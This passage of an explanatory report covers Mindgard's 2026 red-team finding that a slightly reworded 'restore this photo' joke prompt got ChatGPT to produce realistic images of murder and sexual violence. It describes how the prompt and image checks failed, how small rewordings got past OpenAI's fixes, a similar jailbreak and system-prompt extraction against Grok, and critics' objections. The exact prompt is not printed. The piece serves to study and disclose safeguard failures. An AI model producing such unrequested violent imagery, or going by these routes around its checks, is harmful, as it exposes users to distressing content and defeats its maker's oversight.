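# ChatGPT's fake crime-scene images and OpenAI's tightened safeguards, June 2026

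## What happened in May and June 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, added protections to the chatbot after Mindgard, a British security firm, showed that it would produce realistic pictures of injured, bound and murdered people. Mindgard got the pictures with a slightly altered version of a joke from social media. OpenAI said it had acted against this type of request, but Mindgard said that small changes of wording still worked. Most public information comes from Mindgard and one BBC investigation, which other outlets retold. Their accounts differ on or leave out some facts, such as when Mindgard found the fault and which models made the pictures.

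### How ChatGPT makes a picture

ChatGPT combines several programs behind one text box. The user types instructions, called a prompt, to a chat model, a program trained on a very large body of text to carry on a conversation. When the user asks for a picture, the chat model sends an instruction to a separate program, the image model. The image model was trained on a great many images with accompanying text, called its training data, and it uses the patterns it learned from them to compose a new picture rather than retrieve a stored photograph. ChatGPT then displays the picture and may give it a title.

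Users can also attach a photo and ask for changes to it, such as removing scratches from an old family portrait. If they don't attach one, the image model has only the instruction and its training to work from, so any "restored" picture is entirely invented.

On 21 April 2026, OpenAI released a new image model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, with a "thinking mode". OpenAI describes both in the model's system card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), which sets out the model's risks and the measures against them. In thinking mode, the system can reason and use tools when making an image. It can search the web, generate several images from one prompt, and turn a simple request into a detailed image. A short prompt can therefore produce a picture with many details the user didn't ask for.

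OpenAI forbids sexual violence, intimate content made without the subject's consent, sexual abuse material involving children, and attempts to get round its safety systems. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* (18 June) reports that the company's guidance on ChatGPT's behaviour also rules out erotica and extreme gore, with exceptions for settings such as science, history, news and art. In early spring, OpenAI postponed an "adult mode" that would have allowed erotic conversation, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), so the ban on erotica still stood when Mindgard ran its tests.

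OpenAI enforces these rules partly with a prompt check, which screens a request before the system makes a picture, and an image check, which screens the finished picture before the user sees it. *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), by the security company Malwarebytes, describes both checks and notes that neither stopped Mindgard's request.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should prevent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that it had found jailbreaks for every system it examined. Some are long and elaborate, while others look like ordinary requests, as Mindgard says its own discovery does. Mindgard specializes in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before others exploit them. Companies hire red-teamers to test products before release,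 and independent firms also test public products unasked, then tell the maker what they found. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, is also a professor of computing at Lancaster University.

Mindgard and OpenAI had a similar exchange in February. According to Malwarebytes, Mindgard published a different technique that got ChatGPT to generate nude images and then add the faces of public figures. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard adjusted its prompt and kept getting concerning images. In June, Mindgard supplied a newly generated example to show that a method of this kind still worked.

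### The viral request

The later episode involved a joke prompt that asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photo when the user had attached none. ChatGPT should have said that the photo was missing, but many people who tried the prompt received a picture, often a very strange one. The prompt drew wide notice on X around 6 June. The headline of Digital Trends' *I asked ChatGPT to restore an image* (2026), listed on 7 June, mentioned a naked man with the head of a fish. The next day, the Taiwanese site TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026) reported that several users had received grotesque and surreal pictures without uploading a file.

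Also on 8 June, a writer for Android Authority tried it. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* tentatively credits the discovery to a post on X by a user named Kris Kashtanova. At first, ChatGPT kept replying, correctly, that there was no image, but a variant of the request produced pictures, "sometimes disgusting" ones. Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures when the writer attached nothing, and the third struck the writer as close to illegal, so the site did not print it. Nobody had yet published Mindgard's altered wording, and the writer was not looking for violence. Evidently, more than one company's product tended to fill a blank with something unpleasant, and this could happen without a deliberate attack.

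When the writer asked ChatGPT what had happened, it called its picture a "hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have pointed out that there was nothing to restore. Hallucination is the usual word for output that has no basis in what the user supplied. The description is accurate enough, but it is poor evidence about the cause, because a chat model can't reliably explain its own workings and will produce a plausible apology for almost any complaint. Android Authority guessed that the viral request made ChatGPT more likely to produce a picture and less likely to ask the questions that would have exposed the missing file.

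### Mindgard's audit and its report to OpenAI

Mindgard researcher Jim Nightingale slightly changed the viral request and found that the new wording produced very different pictures, which were violent, sexual or both. Garraghan said he was most troubled that the prompt did not specify such content, and he called it "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction". That may be generous, because the wording, as Malwarebytes describes it, did more to invite strong material than a plain request to mend a photo would. By every account, though, the prompt named no scene, injury or victim, and ChatGPT added those itself.

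Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, a post of 14 July, dates the firm's audit of "a viral prompt" in ChatGPT to early May. That date is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record, because the request became widely known only a month later. The joke may have circulated in a smaller group in the spring before Kashtanova's post made it popular. Mindgard may also have called the prompt viral in hindsight, or misdated its own work by some weeks. IBTimes UK reports that Mindgard told OpenAI of its findings in May, which fits the earlier date, but that report also relies on Mindgard, and OpenAI did not say in its press statement when it received them. The July post is more precise about Grok, the rival chatbot from Elon Musk's company. Mindgard found on 11 June that the same request worked there, reported it on 12 June and received an automated response the same day.

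About six weeks passed between the audit and the press coverage of 18 June if Mindgard's dates are right, but less than two weeks if its work began only when the joke became popular.

Mindgard says OpenAI first replied with an automated message. The researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, and they say minor changes got round the block. OpenAI has not confirmed that it tried to block the prompt at that stage. The Android Authority writer's first attempts with the original joke failed on 8 June. Those failures are equally consistent with a block already being in place and with the ordinary variability of chat models, which can answer the same prompt differently each time. A few attempts by one journalist cannot show which explanation is right.

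### The pictures

BBC journalists reviewed examples of the images, and IBTimes UK reported their descriptions. One showed a man with a severe head wound. Another showed a bloodied young woman, with details that Mindgard interpreted as signs of sexual violence; ChatGPT had titled it "Grim crime scene aftermath". A third, titled "abandoned in fear and restraint", showed a frightened young woman bound and gagged in a dirty room. Others contained nudity and sexual posing. Malwarebytes mentions pictures of dead women.

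The people in the pictures were synthetic adults, and none of the examples in this group was a deepfake, meaning a fabricated picture of an identifiable person. Nightingale nonetheless said that some of them left him "shaken, and in tears". He argued that they were partly derived from photographs of real victims in the training data, but the pictures alone are not enough to establish this.

The images' realism seems to have disturbed the researchers as much as what they showed. Mindgard compared them to leaked crime-scene photographs and illicit phone footage. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), which covered the firm's later work on Grok, reported that Grok's pictures looked more stylised than ChatGPT's. Most of the ChatGPT examples reached the public only as descriptions or in redacted form, which is a decent way to treat such material but leaves outsiders dependent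 on the few people who saw the originals. The June press coverage describes a handful of pictures without saying how many attempts it took to get them. It establishes that the reworded request could produce such images, but not how often it did.

### OpenAI's response

The BBC put the findings to OpenAI before publishing them, and the company then said publicly that after "investigating this trend" it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". It added that it was still monitoring the issue and deploying further protections, that it already had several layers of safeguards, and that it combines automated systems with human review. It also said it has measures to stop users from uploading content that breaks its rules, but these have little bearing on this case, because the user uploads nothing and ChatGPT produces the forbidden content.

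The word "trend" suits a fad on X better than a private report from a security firm, but it leaves unclear whether OpenAI was responding to Mindgard's message, the popular joke, or journalists' questions about both. Malwarebytes wrote that Mindgard's May report had apparently still gone unanswered when Mindgard published its own account. This is consistent with an automated acknowledgement, if such a message doesn't count as an answer. The publication date is uncertain. Malwarebytes gives it as 22 June, but IBTimes UK was already quoting Nightingale's report on 18 June. Either an earlier version existed, perhaps one that Mindgard had shared with reporters, or one of the dates is wrong.

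OpenAI has disclosed very little about the change. Its statement shows that the company knew of the problem, wanted to prevent such output, and changed something. OpenAI did not say whether it changed the prompt check, the image check or one of the models, what day the change took effect, or how it tested the change. It also did not define "this type of prompt", so the safeguard could block only one joke and its near copies, or any request to restore a missing picture.

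Mindgard thinks OpenAI made the narrower change. In its July post, Mindgard guessed that the company had added "a pretty simple classifier", meaning a model that sorts text or images into categories such as allowed and forbidden. It inferred this from a follow-up audit in which minor variations of the prompt still produced the same behaviour. The inference is reasonable, but the researchers could see only ChatGPT's inputs and outputs, not the steps in between.

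It is also unclear which of OpenAI's fixes Mindgard's tests bypassed. Mindgard says OpenAI quietly tried to block the prompt at some point after the May report, then introduced "additional safeguards" after the BBC's inquiry. IBTimes UK ties the bypass most clearly to the first attempt, but also reports in general terms that small changes still worked. InternetUA reports that the researchers found ways around the new restrictions after OpenAI introduced them. Only Mindgard's July post, written about a month after OpenAI's statement, clearly covers the period after the second fix, and it says Mindgard was still waiting for "a satisfactory fix".

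### Which models made them

IBTimes UK names the chat model as GPT-5.4. Reports disagree on whether that was OpenAI's newest public model at the time. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) calls it the latest version. CE Report's *Researchers raise concerns over ChatGPT image safeguards*, which relays the Turkish news agency Anadolu, refers to the latest public version, and TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) to the current one. InternetUA calls GPT-5.4 the last but one. All four outlets were summarising the same BBC report, so the three-to-one majority carries less weight than it would if they were independent, and a single loose paraphrase could explain the disagreement. GPT-5.4 may also have been the newest model when Mindgard began and had a successor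 by the time the story appeared.

The chat model accepts or refuses a request and writes the instruction for the image model, which determines what the picture looks like, so the chat model's version matters less for the pictures themselves. The reports do not name the image model, but it was probably ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI had released it on 21 April, about two weeks before the date Mindgard gives for its audit and more than six weeks before the joke became popular, and ChatGPT's users would normally get a new image model. The realism that struck the researchers also suggests Images 2.0, since OpenAI itself named heightened realism as a new risk of that model. This is an inference that neither OpenAI nor Mindgard has confirmed in the published accounts, and nobody has said whether thinking mode was on.

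If the inference is wrong, the most likely alternative is the previous model, ChatGPT Images 1.5. The two models share much of their protection because OpenAI built the core safeguards for Images 2.0 on the same foundations as those for Images 1.5. It then added others for the risks of a more capable model.

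## OpenAI's view that layered checks can be repaired as faults appear

OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT does not always follow the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI's companion post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with them. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail on an unfamiliar request. OpenAI's remedy is "defense in depth". It adds other safeguards around the model, each of them imperfect, monitors how people use the product, and fixes the faults that emerge.

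Layering checks is attractive because one check can catch what another misses. Suppose a prompt check misses one bad request in ten and an image check misses one bad picture in ten. If their errors are independent, only one case in a hundred gets past both. If the cases that fool one check also tend to fool the other, more get through, up to one in ten. On this view, what happened in June was close to ordinary maintenance. Outsiders found a gap, and OpenAI added safeguards and continued monitoring.

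### One request through the system

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is the fullest public description of the barriers that were probably in place when Mindgard ran its tests. OpenAI trains the chat model to follow the content rules, so the model can decline a request at the outset. If it accepts, safety classifiers that read only text check the request before it goes further, and the system refuses any request they find to break the rules.

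A request that passes those checks goes to a "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI also calls a monitor. OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies, and it can process both text and pictures. The monitor checks everything about to enter the image model, including any photo the user has uploaded, and generation stops if it finds a violation. If the user uploads nothing, as with the viral request, this stage is just a second check of the prompt.

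The image model then makes the picture. In thinking mode, OpenAI has added a protection at this stage that it calls safe completion. It trained the system to respond to a request for forbidden content with an acceptable picture instead of the one requested. This training probably helps most when the request is recognisably bad.

The monitor examines the picture before the user sees it, and the system withholds the picture if the monitor finds a violation. This stage matters most for Mindgard's finding because the monitor doesn't have to predict from the words what the picture will contain. The same monitor also checks the inputs, so a weakness in it could affect two of the three automatic checks. The one-in-a-hundred calculation doesn't hold when checks share errors in this way.

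Some protections help only after ChatGPT has delivered a picture. OpenAI attaches metadata under the C2PA industry standard and an invisible watermark, which help to establish that ChatGPT made the picture. These could help someone who sees a fake crime-scene photograph on social media, but not the user who has just received one from ChatGPT. OpenAI also monitors use "offline", meaning after the event. The company told the press in June that it combines automated systems with human review, but its system card describes human reviewers only for biological misuse, such as pictures that might help a novice make a toxin. OpenAI has not made public how often or how soon a person looks at violent pictures.

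OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated tools that analyse users' content and behaviour at scale, and says the company revokes access when it detects people who may be planning or carrying out violence. Revoking access makes sense against a determined abuser, but it is little help when ChatGPT produces a violent picture that the user never asked for, because there is nobody to ban.

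### What changed in Images 2.5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a revised set of checks. The first stage uses policy checks based on large language models, the kind of program that also powers the chat, in place of the text classifiers described in the April card. Such a model can apply a written policy to a whole request and should depend less on resemblance to known bad prompts. OpenAI also says it trained the monitor to reason about "prompt intent" as well as content policies.

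OpenAI also now analyzes uploaded images together with their prompts to detect malicious edits. A photo of a clothed classmate is harmless, and a request to change someone's outfit may be too, but together they can amount to a request for a fake nude, which a system that checks the photo and the prompt separately could miss.

OpenAI names no incident as the reason for these changes, and some of them would have made little difference in June. The reworded request came with no photo, so there was nothing to combine. Judging intent is more relevant, but most people who tried the original joke presumably wanted a laugh, and a monitor could correctly infer that and still allow the request. Some of the new wording may also describe the existing system more fully rather than reflect new engineering. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of unsafe pictures that got past every check did not fall by a statistically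 significant amount.

### The rules on gore and sexual content

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bans only one kind of content outright, sexual material involving minors. It classes erotica, extreme gore and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex as "sensitive" content, which the model should also avoid except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable settings. The rule covers text, sound and pictures. Users and outside developers cannot switch it off, but OpenAI can. In a comment beside the rule, the company said it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, but promised to keep "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

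That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, but no change to this rule. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request to restore a photo that nobody attached has such a premise, but OpenAI does not connect the update with the viral request.

The usage policies are a separate document that applies to users rather than models. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November. It bans sexual violence and circumventing safeguards, but it has no general ban on gore. It mentions graphic violence only when prohibiting users from exposing minors to it. An adult who accidentally receives a gory picture has therefore broken no rule on gore, and the failure lies in the system.

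The same policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", which fairly describes what independent red-teamers do to public products. This ban is hard to reconcile with a method that relies on finding faults in use. OpenAI can learn of faults from its own monitoring and from testers it has approved, but it learned of the reworded request from a firm that, as far as the published accounts show, it had not asked to look for faults.

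Under another exception in the Model Spec, a model should generally comply when users ask it to transform sensitive material they supplied, because they already have it. Restoring a scratched photograph of war dead might qualify. But the model must not add new forbidden content or "create or infer missing parts" of that material. The exception does not apply to the pictures Mindgard obtained, because no photo was attached and the model had to create the whole image.

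Exceptions like these make a rule much harder to enforce than a flat ban. A lecturer preparing a first-aid course and a man who wants to frighten a former partner might both request the same picture of a deep head wound. Under a flat ban, the image check would only have to recognise the wound. OpenAI's rule also depends on the picture's purpose, which the picture itself seldom shows. The prompt may state a purpose, but anyone can type a false one. Under the Model Spec, the model must also assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and must never ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse. The rule also gives no measure of what counts as "extreme". Strict checks would therefore block the lecturer, which is over-refusal, while loose ones would let the threat through.

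A flat ban also requires judgement, for instance about whether a figure in a picture is under 18, but it doesn't require judging the user's purpose. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, doubts that models can judge purpose at all. "Models do not understand intent. They do not understand context," Chowdhury said, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI concedes only that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, and treats this as a reason to write more specific rules.

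People also disagree about where the line should be. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of a series of prompts, then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered in areas including sexual or graphic content, politics and criticism of pseudoscience. The study tested judgements of written replies, so it is only indirect evidence about pictures.

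### The argument for fewer refusals

In March 2025, Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained why the company had chosen to forbid less, even though forbidding more could make enforcement easier. She was writing about the launch of image generation in GPT-4o, which could produce photorealistic pictures and transform ones that users supplied, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Jang wrote that OpenAI aimed to replace blanket refusals in sensitive areas with a more precise approach "focused on preventing real-world harm".

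Jang argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what other people may create, and that they are bad at predicting what people will want to make. Broad restrictions feel safe because nobody counts the jokes, lessons and artworks they prevent. Refusals can also insult people, as when earlier models declined to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was offensive. Jang thought a complete ban on swastikas would hinder education, and preferred to work on better ways of detecting harmful uses. For users under 18, the company chose stricter protection throughout.

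Jang expected mistakes, and expected the policies to change as OpenAI saw how people used the product. Jang regarded such changes as the purpose of releasing the product in stages, not as an admission of failure.

This is a good argument about requests that people actually make, but a weaker defence of what happened in June. No user's creative freedom depends on receiving a picture of a murder victim instead of a repaired photo, and Jang did not say that it did. Permissive rules help the film-maker or nurse who wants a picture of a wound, but they may also make things worse for people who wanted nothing of the kind, because checks that must allow some gore have to make finer distinctions. How serious this is depends partly on what counts as real-world harm. The people in Mindgard's pictures did not exist, but the researcher who saw them was distressed, and Jang acknowledges in the essay that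 images can shock in a way that text does not.

### The shelved adult mode

OpenAI planned to go further with written erotica. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should "treat adult users like adults", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, and allow erotica for those who had verified their age. The company first scheduled this "adult mode" for December 2025, then for early 2026. In March it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Android Authority says OpenAI wanted research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided.

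One obstacle was inaccurate age verification. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, and the product had about 100 million underage users each week. If that rate held for all of them, about 12 million minors would have passed as adults. OpenAI held the feature back instead of releasing it and repairing it later, which suggests that it does not rely on later repairs for every risk.

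Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported from Brazil that by September the adult mode still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotica remained. Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot* describes a text-only mode that would have kept explicit images off limits, so the plan would not have made Mindgard's pictures acceptable anyway.

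### How a forbidden picture passed the image check

OpenAI can easily explain why the prompt checks failed, because the reworded request named no injury or victim and so contained little for them to detect. But only the image check could then have clearly detected the problem, and it passed pictures of severe wounds and apparent sexual violence that had no scientific, historical, news or artistic purpose. OpenAI has not argued that its rules allowed the pictures.

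The explanation most favorable to OpenAI is that the image check stopped most such pictures and Mindgard saw the few that got through. Layered checks always miss some, and OpenAI could reduce the number by blocking the prompts that produce them. Alternatively, the image check may have consistently missed this kind of picture, perhaps because it classified realistic crime scenes as news or film material, or because OpenAI had set a high bar for "extreme". In that case, any other prompt that produced the same kind of picture would also get through, and OpenAI would have to fix the image check itself, which it has not said it changed.

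## Mindgard's view that the fault lies in the model

Mindgard thinks more safeguards would not fix the main fault, which is in the model itself. In its July post, it argued that a company that trains a model on offensive imagery can't expect safeguards to stop such material from resurfacing. On this view, the model already tended to produce such pictures, and OpenAI's checks had only hidden that tendency.

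### The firm and its researchers

Mindgard grew out of Peter Garraghan's research at Lancaster University. According to Mindgard's *Offensive Security for AI Systems & Agents*, the firm was founded in 2022, sells a platform that tests customers' AI systems by attacking them, and has uncovered more than 175 publicly disclosed AI vulnerabilities through its research. Garraghan is now the firm's chief science officer. He also directs the university's Secure AI Laboratory, has published over 80 research articles and advises the British government on AI security, according to Lancaster University's *Professor Peter Garraghan*.

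Jim Nightingale, who found the reworded request, is a content writer and former academic who specialises in AI writing and prompt engineering (wording prompts to get a particular result), according to Mindgard's *Jim Nightingale*. He also writes on Medium as "Jim the AI Whisperer". Skill with words helps with this kind of discovery because an outsider testing ChatGPT has little to work with except the text box.

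Mindgard earns more when companies worry about their AI products. One of the July post's "key takeaways" is that organisations need independent red-teaming, which Mindgard sells. Four weeks later, Mindgard (2026) announced $30 million in new investment and named OpenAI first among the companies whose products it had found flaws in. Lancaster University's *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company* lists ChatGPT among the findings that put the firm on front pages. Critics have called the June finding marketing. The commercial interest is a reason to ask how Mindgard chose its examples, but not to doubt that the pictures exist, since BBC journalists saw some of them and OpenAI did not dispute them in its public statement.

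### The argument

Mindgard has not laid out its case step by step, but its statements amount to something like this:

1. The reworded request named no subject for the picture.
2. ChatGPT still produced pictures of sexual violence and murder.
3. When a request leaves the subject open, the model's own tendencies determine what the picture shows.
4. The model therefore tends towards sexual violence and murder.
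5. Safeguards block some requests and some finished pictures, but they don't change what the model tends to produce.
6. Adding safeguards therefore leaves the fault in place, and another wording can expose it.

Mindgard never states the third step, but it is plausible given how image models work. In training, a model learns which visual features go with which words and with each other. A prompt makes some pictures more probable than others, and the model produces one of them. A vague prompt leaves many more possibilities than a detailed one, and training determines which of them are likely. Nightingale had something like this in mind when he wrote of "the darkness of some corners of latent space and training images", as Malwarebytes quotes him. Latent space is a model's internal map of possible pictures, on which similar ones lie close together. Mindgard's claim that ChatGPT made the pictures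 "of its own volition" therefore doesn't require the model to have a will, because a vague request and a skewed set of likely pictures would be enough to produce them.

But the request, though vague about the subject, was not neutral. Mindgard says that changing a word or two turned merely creepy pictures into objectionable ones. If so small a change had so large an effect, the new words must have carried information, and by Mindgard's description they hinted that strong material was acceptable. A human illustrator who took the same hint would probably draw something disturbing too.

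The hint still doesn't explain everything. A picture can be strong because it shows surgery, a battlefield, a car crash or two consenting adults. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the request pointed to a bound woman in a dirty room, a subject ChatGPT supplied itself. Mindgard's fourth step therefore holds at most in the weaker sense that ChatGPT is prone to depict violence, often sexual violence against women, when a prompt hints at forbidden material without naming any. That would be a serious fault, but a narrower one than the dark character that Mindgard describes as "always lurking" beneath a cheerful surface.

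Mindgard also shifts between claims about what the model can do and claims about what it tends to do. A single picture proves that ChatGPT can produce a realistic murder scene, but it can't establish that the model tends to draw gore for people who haven't asked for it. Only that tendency would be a fault, because OpenAI's rules allow gore in news, history and art, and a model that serves those purposes has to be able to draw a wound.

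It is also unclear which model would have the tendency, because the published accounts don't include the chat model's instructions to the image model. If the chat model turned an open request into a description of a murdered woman, the image model drew what it was instructed to draw. The title "Grim crime scene aftermath" shows that some part of the system described the scene in words, although perhaps only after the picture existed. The right fix depends on which model is responsible, since retraining the image model would do little about a chat model that generates descriptions of violent scenes. Training the chat model to detect that the photo is missing might stop this whole family of requests from producing such images, without changing the image model.

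The claim that safeguards don't change the model's tendencies is also too simple. It fits the prompt check and the image check, but OpenAI's refusal training directly changes the chat model's behaviour. Mindgard could fairly reply that this training is shallow, since jailbreaks keep getting past it.

### The comparison with Grok

In July Mindgard published a comparison that supports its argument better than the ChatGPT pictures do alone. It had given Grok the same request and also got sexual and violent pictures, but of a different kind. Since the wording was the same, the difference must come from the two systems or from the way Mindgard sampled them.

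Mindgard likened ChatGPT's violent pictures to realistic forensic photography. The sexual ones looked amateurish and showed people being degraded or abused. Mindgard found Grok's violent pictures closer to an adults-only horror film, such as *Event Horizon* (1997), and its sexual ones closer to studio centrefolds from *Penthouse* or *Playboy*. Grok's pictures could also be graphic, and one that Mindgard published shows a dead woman covered in gore, apparently after a beating. But the firm concluded that OpenAI's system seemed to default to "the darkest, most degrading realism it could muster", while Grok leaned towards the cinematic.

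The result surprised Mindgard because Grok had the worse reputation. In separate research, the firm had extracted Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, and found that Grok then produced detailed guidance on illegal and dangerous activities. Mindgard says the researcher had not explicitly asked for anything prohibited, so the firm sees the same pattern in text as in images.

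Garraghan told Axios that the two sets of pictures could differ because of the material each company used in training. That is a reasonable guess, but the pictures alone can't confirm it. Companies also tune image models after the main training, often towards styles that users like, which could make one model's output glossier than another's. Safeguards could produce the same effect. If both models made realistic and stylised gore equally often, but Grok's safeguards caught mainly the realistic kind, anyone who saw only the pictures that got through would think Grok's model produced milder images.

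The two companies also tell users to expect different things. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, warns in its terms of service that the chatbot may respond with sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or use suggestive language. A glamour nude from Grok may therefore depart less from its maker's expectations than the same picture from ChatGPT would.

Axios reviewed the prompt and tried it on Grok, which repeatedly refused to make a picture. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and gave Axios a video of the jailbreak still working the previous weekend. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

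The refusals Axios received are compatible with Mindgard's video. If the prompt worked one time in ten and each attempt was independent, five attempts would all fail 59% of the time, while twenty would have an 88% chance of at least one success. SpaceXAI may also have changed something after Mindgard reported the problem, or Grok may have treated Axios's and Mindgard's accounts differently. The test shows that the jailbreak was unreliable on Grok, which Mindgard does not mention in its post. Mindgard calls the prompt "almost a skeleton key" that also works on various other models, but Grok is the only one named in the post.

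### The missing counts

Like the June press coverage, Mindgard's July post describes selected pictures without giving the number of attempts. It also omits the share of attempts that produced violating images and the results of a control condition, a comparison in which the researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. No such figures from Mindgard were known as of early December 2026.

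The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against the sexual exploitation of children online, explains why this matters in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*. It points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts (one in two) mean something very different from 500 in 10 million (one in 20,000). A rising number of failures may also mean only that the testers have become better at finding them.

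Others who tested Grok have reported how often it failed. Malwarebytes cites a test by reporters in which Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. Those prompts were a different kind from Mindgard's request, so the results don't apply to it. But they show that Grok failed most of the time in both rounds, and a later tester could use them to check whether it had improved.

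Mindgard would have had a useful control if it had run the original joke as many times as the altered version. Many people tried the original in June, providing a rough control. They mostly reported surreal or disgusting pictures rather than murder scenes, which suggests that the altered words mattered a good deal. Mindgard also used several variations of the prompt, and the captions in its July post don't show which wording produced which picture, so the worst pictures may have come from the versions that hinted most strongly.

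Another weakness of the comparison with Grok is that ChatGPT may look worse partly because Mindgard tested it more. Garraghan told Axios that if the firm spent more time on the jailbreak, "you will find worse stuff", which suggests that the worst picture found from any model depends partly on how long someone has looked. By its own dates, Mindgard began testing ChatGPT weeks before Grok, and it doesn't say how many hours it spent on either. On the other hand, a firm looking for alarming pictures had every reason to show the worst that Grok produced, and Mindgard instead reported that Grok was less horrifying than it had expected.

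Several of Mindgard's conclusions hold without counts. The altered request could produce realistic pictures of sexual violence and murder, ChatGPT supplied the violent details, and the image check failed on more than one image. There is also a rough lower limit on how often this happened, because if Nightingale worked by hand, he could have made hundreds or perhaps thousands of attempts, but not millions. Five violent pictures in 5,000 attempts would be one in a thousand. That rate would be far too high for a product with as many users as ChatGPT if ordinary requests could produce such pictures, but no published evidence shows that they could.

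Mindgard's statements about what ChatGPT usually does are less well supported. Saying that a system "defaults" to degrading realism or shows a "preference" for abusive pictures is a claim about how often it produces them compared with everything else. The ranking of ChatGPT below Grok is also provisional. It is the impression of experienced people who saw many of the pictures, and it may well be right, but another team could not check it from what Mindgard has published.

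### The inference about OpenAI's repair

Mindgard also guessed that OpenAI's fix was only a simple added classifier, which would mean that OpenAI left the model's tendency unchanged. OpenAI already used text classifiers, so teaching one to recognise the joke and its close copies would have been a quick response. Such a narrow block would miss slightly different wordings, and Mindgard found that these did get through.

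But a broader repair that only partly worked would look much the same. Suppose OpenAI had trained the chat model to notice missing photos, and this had cut the share of violent pictures from 30% to 3% for every wording. A persistent tester would still get one before long, and might conclude that OpenAI had not addressed the cause. Comparing how often each wording worked before and after the repair could distinguish the two explanations. A narrow block would make the original wording fail almost every time but leave its variants working as often as before, while a broader repair would lower the rate for all of them. Mindgard was in a good position to make this comparison, because it had the prompts and had used them before OpenAI acted.

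### A more modest reading

Some researchers drew a conclusion that needs less evidence. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, took the viral pictures as a sign of how little is known about these models. A joke on social media had brought out behaviour that OpenAI apparently hadn't anticipated, which supports his view however often the prompts worked. His view also somewhat weakens Mindgard's more confident claims. If people understand so little about why these systems produce what they do, a firm that sees only the prompts and the pictures can't be sure that the cause is a tendency towards violence in the model, or that OpenAI's fix left that tendency unchanged.

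## The critics' view that the finding was overstated

Many of the programmers who discussed Mindgard's account on the forum Hacker News in June 2026 thought it exaggerated a trivial finding. Some only jeered, but others raised serious objections. They said the request hinted at the pictures it produced, the result was hard to repeat, gore is easy to find online, Mindgard profits from alarm, and tighter filters would make ChatGPT worse for everyone else. One commenter disliked the pictures but could not think of any large or likely harm they would do.

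### The hint in the request

Critics objected most to the claim that ChatGPT had produced the pictures "spontaneously", pointing to the hint in the reworded request. One commenter argued that nobody who received an email with the same hint and no attachment would imagine a pleasant picture. On this view, ChatGPT made a sensible guess about the missing photo and drew it.

The objection shows that "spontaneously" was the wrong word, but it does not excuse the result. A person who received that email might well imagine something awful, but would reply that the attachment was missing. If the hint was as plain as the critics say, the prompt check should have caught it, and if it was too faint for the check to detect, ChatGPT supplied more of the violence itself.

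Android Authority reported that the original joke had also produced disturbing images. Some critics replied that even the joke implied that the photo was awkward in some way. Others pointed out that a photo can be awkward because it shows its owner in a swimsuit or shows a mess the cat made. Either way, Mindgard's wording was not needed to produce disturbing images, although it may have been needed to produce realistic murder scenes.

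Another critic compared ChatGPT to a library, which also holds gory books. But librarians don't give visitors gory books they didn't ask for, whereas ChatGPT produced gory images when asked to repair a photograph.

### Failed attempts to repeat it

At least three commenters said they could not reproduce the result, and two of them said ChatGPT replied that there was no image. One wondered whether OpenAI had already fixed the fault. That is possible, since Mindgard believed OpenAI had tried to block the prompt before announcing new safeguards.

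Three failures are weak evidence. If each person tried once and the attempts were independent, all three would fail about one time in twenty even if the request worked 63% of the time. If it worked 90% of the time, that would happen one time in a thousand. The failures therefore count against the idea that ChatGPT almost always answered with gore, at least by the time these people tried, but it could still have done so fairly often.

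### Gore elsewhere online

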